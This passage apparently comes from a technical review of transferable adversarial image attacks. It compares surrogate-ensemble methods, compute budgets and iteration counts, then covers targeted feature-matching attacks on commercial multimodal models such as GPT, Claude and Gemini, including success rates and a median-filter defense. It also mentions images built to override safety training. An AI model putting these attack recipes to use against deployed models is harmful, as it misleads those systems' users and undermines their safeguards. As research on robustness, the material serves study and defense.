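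| 4, fixed | 5 levels of brightness | 200 | 74.9% |
| All 20 | 1 | 200 | 93.2% |
| 4, fixed | 20 copies altered by frequency (SSA) | 800 | 92.6% |
| 4, fixed | 21 points (variance tuning) | 840 | 85.9% |

At 200 evaluations, 20 surrogates with one image copy each beat four surrogates with five copies each by 18 points. Even with 800 evaluations, four surrogates did slightly worse than 20 surrogates with 200. Using separately trained networks evidently adds more useful variation than giving one network slightly different images.

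Random resizing needs fewer resources than either. It raised success with the four fixed surrogates by 14 points without extra evaluations, nearly as much as drawing four from 20 did. Combining resizing with drawing reached 90.6 percent, only 2 points more than drawing alone, so the two methods seem to fix much of the same problem. Across eight base attacks, drawing four surrogates from 20 raised success by 8.5 points on average, but by only 3 points for the strongest attack, which was already at 92.9 percent.

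### Targeted attacks and running times

For targeted attacks, Yang's team used a pool of four networks (three from the Inception family and a ResNet), with 100 iterations and a step size of 2. They also used momentum, random resizing and blurred gradients. They tested the attacks on four unseen networks, all adversarially trained.

| Surrogates per iteration | Gradient evaluations per image | Success on the pool | Success on unseen models | Minutes per 1,000 images |
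|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, fixed | 300 | 82.6% | 22.1% | 38.5 |
| 3, drawn from 4 | 300 | 99.1% | 33.1% | 37.9 |
| 2, drawn from 4 | 200 | 99.2% | 30.4% | 25.7 |

The fixed attack has a lower success rate on the pool because it uses only three of the four networks. On unseen models, drawing two surrogates at a time gained 8.3 points over the fixed three and took a third less time. With 100 iterations, the attack that draws two can use every network in the pool many times. Changing the surrogates evidently didn't keep it from reaching the target class, the way random changes to the picture did in Huang's shorter attacks of 2017.

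Drawing surrogates from a pool reduces gradient computation, but the attacker still has to store the pool. Twenty networks take up about a fifth of the memory of a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Loading each network only when needed avoids this but takes longer. In Yang's test, drawing two surrogates from 20 this way took 5.3 minutes for 1,000 images, almost the same as the 5.4 minutes for four fixed surrogates, but the success rate was still about 10 points higher.

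### Forty surrogates from one training run

Attackers can also make a pool from one network. *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) starts with a trained ResNet-50 and trains it for ten more epochs at a high, constant learning rate, which keeps the weights from converging. Saving the weights four times per epoch gives 40 versions of the network. The attack uses one version per iteration, in random order, and repeats that order once it has used all 40.

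In SEA's notation, this attack has K = 1 and S = 40, and it predates SEA by three years. With 50 iterations, it needs 50 gradient evaluations per image, the same number as an attack on the original network. The perturbation limit was strict, at ε = 4, and the eight unseen models included another ResNet-50. The table gives averages over these eight models for untargeted attacks.

| Surrogate | Average success |
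|---|---|
| Original network | 23.1% |
| Original network with random noise added to its weights | 31.4% |
| One network with the average weights of the 40 versions | 50.3% |
| Original network, with momentum and random resizing | 53.7% |
| 40 versions, one per iteration | 70.9% |
| 40 versions, with momentum and random resizing | 81.6% |

The single network with averaged weights accounts for 27 of the 48 points gained, even though it has no variety. Gubri and colleagues attribute much of the effect to flatness. The extra training moves the network to a region where small changes to the weights matter less, and adversarial images computed there also sit on flatter parts of the loss surface. Variety between the versions would then account for most of the other 21 points. Together, the versions label 70.8 percent of clean pictures correctly, compared with 76.1 percent for the original network.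 In this they resemble the undertrained networks that made good surrogates in earlier tests.

Success was 95.4 percent on the unseen ResNet-50 but 25.3 percent on Inception v3, because the 40 versions of one ResNet still share a design. The extra training, ten epochs over 1.2 million pictures, takes about 12 million gradient evaluations, enough to attack 240,000 images for 50 iterations each. This much training is reasonable for a large batch, or when no suitable networks are available for download. For a few thousand images, drawing from a pool of downloaded networks takes far less computation.

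### Four ways to combine surrogates

Other researchers have kept the ensemble fixed and changed how the attack combines the gradients. Four methods appear in most recent comparisons.

SVRE borrows variance reduction from the training of networks. In each iteration, it computes the average gradient of all surrogates at the current image x, then moves a working copy z through a series of inner steps. Each inner step picks one surrogate k at random and uses

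∇J_k(z) − ∇J_k(x) + (average gradient at x)

The subtraction removes most of what is specific to surrogate k and keeps the change in its gradient between x and z. The inner steps make the method slow.

AdaEA weights each surrogate by how much its gradient helps fool the other surrogates, and it filters out parts of the gradient on which the surrogates disagree. It must store many gradients to do this, so it uses a lot of memory.

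CWA looks for an image near an optimum of every surrogate's loss. Around the optimum pᵢ of surrogate i, the loss is roughly

J(pᵢ) + ½ · (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ)

where Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives. The second term is small if the optima lie close together or if the loss is flat around them, and CWA encourages both. In the version Liu's team used, it steps through the surrogates in turn, then takes a further step in the direction of the total movement. This needs only one gradient evaluation per surrogate and copy, about the same as plain averaging.

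SMER also uses one surrogate at a time over many inner steps. It adjusts the weight given to each surrogate by reinforcement learning, but doesn't smooth out the differences between their gradients.

Yang's team ran all four on the fixed set of four surrogates, with momentum and ten iterations:

| Method | Average success | Minutes per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 72.6% | 5.4 |
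| CWA | 73.2% | 9.1 |
| AdaEA | 73.8% | 88.7 |
| SVRE | 79.8% | 36.8 |
| SMER | 80.4% | 92.9 |
| Plain averaging, 4 drawn from 20 | 88.4% | 5.9 |

SMER gained 8 points but took 17 times as long. Plain averaging with 20 SSA copies reached 92.6 percent in 113 minutes, only about a fifth longer than SMER. With blurred gradients instead of plain momentum, CWA reached only 65.1 percent, compared with 79.0 for plain averaging. One advantage of the four methods over drawing from a pool is that they need only four networks.

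*Ensemble Non-Attention*, from November 2025, compares the methods with only four surrogates: two small transformers, a ResNet-18 and Inception v3. The attacks used momentum and random resizing, with ε = 8. The paper also introduces its own method, NAMEA, which adds two gradients, one computed in the usual way and one computed after covering the part of the picture that most influences the surrogate.

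| Method | Success on transformers | Success on convolutional networks | Seconds per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 50.0% | 63.5% | 0.03 | 4.5 GB |
| CWA | 61.4% | 70.3% | 0.05 | 4.5 GB |
| AdaEA | 54.8% | 63.9% | 0.10 | 22.1 GB |
| SVRE | 55.8% | 70.4% | 0.21 | 10.2 GB |
| SMER | 72.1% | 78.5% | 0.70 | 6.1 GB |
| NAMEA | 77.5% | 83.7% | 0.91 | 6.5 GB |

CWA seems to offer the best trade-off here, gaining 7 to 11 points in less than twice the time of plain averaging. SMER and NAMEA gain much more but take over 20 times as long as plain averaging. The comparison doesn't show how well plain averaging would do with that much time, for instance by using 20 copies of the picture. In both sets of timings, CWA takes about 1.7 times as long as plain averaging and SVRE about seven times. AdaEA took 16 times as long in Yang's test but about three times as long in this one,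 presumably because of differences in software or settings.

### More models or more iterations

None of these experiments varied both K and T while keeping K × T constant. Liu's team varied K at 40 iterations, and Yang's team varied K at ten. The studies of iterations described earlier mostly kept the surrogates fixed. Comparing the gain from doubling K with the gain from doubling T therefore gives only a rough idea of how to divide the budget.

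Untargeted attacks with momentum get most of the benefit of iterating in the first ten iterations. In Dong's early test with eight surrogates, increasing the iterations from 8 to 20 added 2 to 3 points. Yang's team kept to ten iterations and gained 20.6 points by increasing the surrogates from four to 20. An attacker with 200 evaluations is therefore very likely better off using 20 surrogates for ten iterations than four surrogates for 50. Some doubt remains because both teams set the step size to α = ε/T, which shrinks as the number of iterations T grows.

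Targeted attacks need more iterations first. The table converts earlier results into points per doubling of computation.

| What doubles | Setting | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations, from 20 to 100 | One surrogate, logit loss, average of 12 pairs | 5 |
| Iterations, from 20 to 100 | Ensemble of similar networks, cross-entropy | 16 |
| Iterations, from 100 to 300 | One surrogate, logit loss, average of 12 pairs | 2 |
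| Surrogates, from 1 to 64 | 40 iterations, ordinary classifiers | At least 5 |

The first and third rows come from Weng's measurements, and the second comes from Zhao's. The last is based on the gain of more than 30 points that Liu and colleagues report on ordinary classifiers. The perturbation limits, losses and unseen models differ, so only large differences are informative. These suggest using the compute budget for iterations up to about 100, then for surrogates.

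The choice between more models and more iterations matters less when surrogates are drawn from a pool, because more iterations then also mean more surrogates. With 40 evaluations, an attacker could draw four surrogates in each of ten iterations or one in each of 40, and either way could use all 20 networks in the pool twice. In Yang's tests at ten iterations, the advantage of drawing over a fixed ensemble grew as K fell towards 1, and Gubri's attack worked well with one surrogate at a time. These papers don't test whether one surrogate per iteration for 40 iterations transfers better than four for ten. Using one at a time needs less memory for gradients, but using four can finish sooner because they can run in parallel.

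## 2024 to 2026: targeted attacks on commercial multimodal models

GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini are multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which can generate text in response to questions about images. A vision encoder converts the image into lists of numbers, called features, and a language model processes these together with the user's text. An MLLM has no fixed list of 1,000 labels, so an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer has no target label whose logit they can raise.

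### Matching features instead of labels

The attacker chooses a target image instead, say a photograph of a fire hydrant, and alters another picture until open vision encoders give it similar features. The usual surrogates are versions of CLIP, the model trained to match pictures with captions. With K encoders f₁ to f_K, the attack minimizes

(1/K) · Σ ( 1 − cos( f_k(x′), f_k(x_target) ) )

within the usual perturbation limit. The rest carries over from attacks on classifiers, including small steps, clipping, ensembles and altered copies. Springer's team had already matched one picture's features to another's in 2021, but to study what networks have in common. Many recent attacks also match the features of separate patches, because one summary of the whole picture leaves out detail.

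For a targeted attack built on open models to transfer, the commercial model's encoder has to represent images much as the open encoders do. Outsiders can't check this directly, so they look at the model's text output.

### Judging success from a description

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) ask the unseen model to describe both the adversarial image and the target image. GPT-4o then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as success. Its instructions assign scores of 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions with the "same subject but different perspectives or missing details".

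These rates can't be compared with a classifier's transfer rates or converted to them, because the two measures differ in two ways whose effects are of unknown size. An attack on a classifier fails if the answer is "bulldog" when the target is "pug", while a judge may well give partial credit. But the judge's standard is also harder to meet in one respect, since a description has to match a whole photograph rather than one label.

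The threshold also matters a great deal. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, scored the same descriptions at several thresholds, using 1,000 pairs of pictures:

| Threshold | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 60.8% | 69.2% |
| 0.6 | 81.4% | 40.8% | 51.4% |
| 0.7 | 73.7% | 31.8% | 41.9% |
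| 0.8 | 54.3% | 17.7% | 25.0% |

At 0.9, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 20.6 percent, so one could report the same attack on the same model as succeeding nine times in ten or one time in five.

A failed attack can also score well above zero. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested four older attacks that reached at most 2 percent on nearly every model but 9 to 16 percent on the open model Gemma 3 27B. Gemma's descriptions may be vague enough to resemble many others, in which case part of any attack's score on that model is not due to the attack.

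The results reproduce well, though, when measured in this one way. Three teams each ran M-Attack, a 2025 method that matches randomly cropped regions, on GPT-5.4 with 1,000 pairs and got 23.4, 23.0 and 21.9 percent.

### Twelve encoders against the models of 2024

In their scaling-law study, Liu and colleagues first tested adversarial images computed on ordinary classifiers against three open multimodal models. The attacks rarely worked with few surrogates, and the gain from adding more varied widely with the model and the target object. The team then switched to 12 open CLIP-type encoders as surrogates, and success again rose roughly with the logarithm of the ensemble size.

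They judged success in two ways. Under the stricter measure, GPT-4 checks whether the description states that the target object is present, and the image fails if the description also mentions noise, poor quality or signs of alteration. The looser measure requires only that the description mention the object. The table gives results on the looser measure. The averages cover six commercial models of the time: Qwen, Hunyuan, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

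| Target object | Average, ε = 8 | Average, ε = 16 | GPT-4o, ε = 8 | GPT-4o, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 59% | 96% | 58% | 99% |
| Bird | 52% | 92% | 56% | 97% |
| Ship | 53% | 88% | 57% | 91% |
| Deer | 40% | 85% | 40% | 89% |
| Car | 22% | 51% | 22% | 52% |

The abstract reports success above 90 percent on GPT-4o, but only three of the five objects reach that rate at the larger limit, and the average over all five is 86 percent. The stricter measure gave rates about 10 percentage points lower at ε = 8. The published results on commercial models don't include the stricter measure at ε = 16, where the noise is easier to see and the gap could be wider.

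Doubling the limit raised the average success rate across all objects and models from 45 to 82 percent. Yuan's team found a similar dependence when it tested its own attack on three commercial models from 2026. The attack succeeded 4, 28, 60 and 80 percent of the time at limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32. The target object mattered about as much as the limit. Liu and colleagues suggest that some classes are less well represented in the models' training data, but that explanation seems doubtful for cars, which are probably common in that data.

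These results are historical. Yuan and colleagues ran SSA-CWA, the algorithm from the scaling study, on 100 pairs against six commercial models of 2026, and it never succeeded. The new test required a match with a particular photograph and apparently used three encoders instead of 12, so the result doesn't cleanly measure how much the models improved. The older attacks may also have done unusually badly in this test. AdvDiffVLM, another older attack, scored 1 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 there and 27.7 percent in Jia's tests, which didn't limit it to ε = 16.

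### Does success fall after 300 iterations?

In 2026, Jia's team and Yuan's team each varied the number of iterations in attacks on commercial models. Both used 100 pairs per model, ε = 16 and a default step size of 1. Jia's team averaged its results over six models and Yuan's over three.

| Iterations | Six models (Jia) | Three models (Yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | – | 29.0% |
| 100 | 69.5% | 48.7% |
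| 300 | 85.5% | 60.0% |
| 400 | 82.5% | – |
| 500 | 84.5% | 62.3% |

The gain up to 300 iterations resembles the 2021 results for targeted attacks on classifiers. All six models did worse at 400 iterations than at 300, which looks like overfitting. The step size was fixed, so shrinking steps can't be the cause.

Sampling error could be. If the true success rate is p and the test uses n independent pairs, the standard error of the measured rate is

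√( p(1 − p)/n )

For p = 0.85 and n = 100, the standard error for a single model is 3.6 percentage points. Averaging over six models would reduce it to 1.5 points if their results were independent. But the attack doesn't depend on the unseen model, so all six were presumably tested on the same 100 adversarial pictures, and a picture that fools one is more likely to fool another. The standard error of the average is therefore between 1.5 and 3.6 points, and that of a difference between two such averages is between about 2 and 5. The 3-point dip could be chance, but the 16-point rise from 100 to 300 iterations is too large to be explained that way.

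This calculation assumes that the runs at 300 and 400 iterations used different pairs. If they used the same pairs, some of the error cancels, and the size of the difference expected by chance depends on how many individual results changed. The dip is 18 fewer successes out of 600. If 60 results changed in either direction, chance alone would typically produce a net difference of about √60, or 8, and 18 would stand out. If 120 changed, the typical difference would be about 11, and 18 would be less remarkable. Correlation between the models makes chance differences larger. Jia and colleagues report only the totals, not how many individual results changed.

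The agreement among the six models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their results clearly move together. Six independent coin flips all come up tails once in 64 tries, but a slightly worse batch of pictures would lower all six rates at once. The default attack scored 85.5 percent on these 100 pairs and 75.0 percent on the full 1,000, and the two strongest rival attacks also did about 10 points better on the small set, so the small set must be easier for every attack.

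Another reason to expect a dip is that 85.5 percent was the best score the team got from 12 combinations of three other settings, tested on 100 pairs per model. One setting was the number of groups into which the attack sorts a picture's patches before matching them. Six groups gave 82.2 percent, eight gave 79.3 and ten gave 85.5, which doesn't look like a smooth effect. If all 12 combinations were equally good and repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would still be about 3 points above the average by chance. A new run at 400 iterations would not benefit from that selection.

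Success also partly recovered at 500 iterations, but steady overfitting should have lowered it further. Yuan's team found no decline by 500 iterations, though it didn't test 400. Noise plus selection is the more likely explanation for the dip, though a small real decline is possible. Running both settings on all 1,000 pairs would reduce the standard error of the difference to between 0.7 and 1.6 points, which would nearly settle the question.

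The two studies support a plateau somewhere after 300 iterations. Going further takes a lot of computation. With five encoders and five altered copies, Jia's attack uses 7,500 gradient evaluations per picture at 300 iterations and 12,500 at 500, compared with 80 for the winning untargeted entry of 2017.

### Three encoders or three times the iterations

Yuan's team also replaced its three CLIP encoders with a single one, ViT-B/16. Success fell to 6 percent on GPT-5.4, 23 percent on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14 percent on Gemini 3 Flash. Together with the iteration test, this gives something the classifier studies lacked, a comparison of models with iterations at the same number of gradient evaluations:

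| Encoders | Iterations | Gradient evaluations | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 14.3% |
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 29.0% |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 48.7% |
| 3 | 300 | 900 | 60.0% |

At 300 evaluations, three encoders succeeded more than three times as often as one. Even with 150 evaluations, they succeeded twice as often as one encoder did with 300. These comparisons assume that the single-encoder attack ran for the default 300 iterations and that each encoder processed one version of the picture per iteration. The classifier results had suggested increasing iterations to about 100 before adding surrogates, but here the second and third encoders were worth adding much earlier.

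The comparison favors the ensemble more than it appears to, because one of the added encoders is far larger than ViT-B/16 and takes much longer per evaluation. That larger encoder may also be a better surrogate. Still, going from 300 to 500 iterations with three encoders gained only 2.3 points, so more iterations on the single encoder seem unlikely to close a 34-point gap.

The evidence is mixed on whether using more than three encoders helps. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper that combines encoders trained in different ways, attributes the failure of an attack called COA to its reliance on one lightweight model. But Jia's team says it gave COA the same five surrogates as its own attack, and COA still averaged 0.1 percent on commercial models. M-Attack's rates on GPT-5.4 were also nearly the same with Yuan's three CLIP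 encoders as with Jia's five surrogates, which added two encoders of other kinds. More varied encoders evidently help only if the attack is able to use that variety.

Yuan's attack averaged 60 percent with momentum and 38 percent without it. The size of the steps can't explain this difference, because 300 steps of 1 add up to almost 19 times the perturbation limit, so reversals hardly matter. The study doesn't report the overall size of the perturbations, which was needed to make the test complete.

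Jia's attack doesn't use momentum, but averages gradients over five copies of the image with altered brightness and color. Removing the copies lowered its success rate from 85.5 to 67.5 percent. The version without copies uses 1,500 evaluations, while the version with copies needs 2,500 to reach 69.5 percent, at 100 iterations. At a small budget, the copies may therefore be no better than extra iterations. They are probably better at a large budget, although nobody ran the version without copies for 1,500 iterations to compare.

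### Newer models and failed transfer

In August 2026, Jia's team tested five newer commercial models on 1,000 pairs each. The attack succeeded 55.7 to 61.4 percent of the time on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6 percent on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2 percent on Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an average of 66.7 percent across the five models. GPT models have become harder to fool since GPT-4o, but the other families show no such trend. In Wang and Ma's tests, for example, attacks succeeded more often on Claude 4.7 (76.5 percent) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2 percent).

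Letting a model reason before it answers made little difference to attack success. Yuan's team measured success rates of 44.5 percent on GPT-5.4 and 46.1 percent on its reasoning version, and the differences for Claude and Gemini were similarly small. This would be expected if the encoder's representation of the image is already wrong before reasoning starts. Preprocessing the image is a more effective defense. A median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighborhood, cut the success rate of Jia's attack from 85.5 to 60.5 percent on the 100-pair set.

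High average success rates for the best attacks can hide how often transfer between multimodal models fails. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), a reproducibility study, found that targeted attacks transfer notably better between models with similar vision encoders, such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and advises against comparing targeted success rates across different designs. Transfer also depends on direction, as it did between DenseNet and VGG networks. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) reports that good transfer from one image-text retrieval model to another doesn't imply good transfer back. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which images meant to override safety training showed little or no transfer between open multimodal models, even when computed on eight of them.

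One reason may be that encoders rely on different parts of the same picture, much as Zeng's team found for classifiers. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) compared the patches that an existing encoder-based attack altered most with those most relevant to the accompanying text. It took the top fifth by each measure and divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one, which gave an average of 0.13. Two sets chosen at random, each a fifth of the picture, would score about 0.11, since they would share 4 percent of the patches and together cover 36 percent. The attack therefore concentrated its changes almost without regard to which parts of the picture were relevant to the text.
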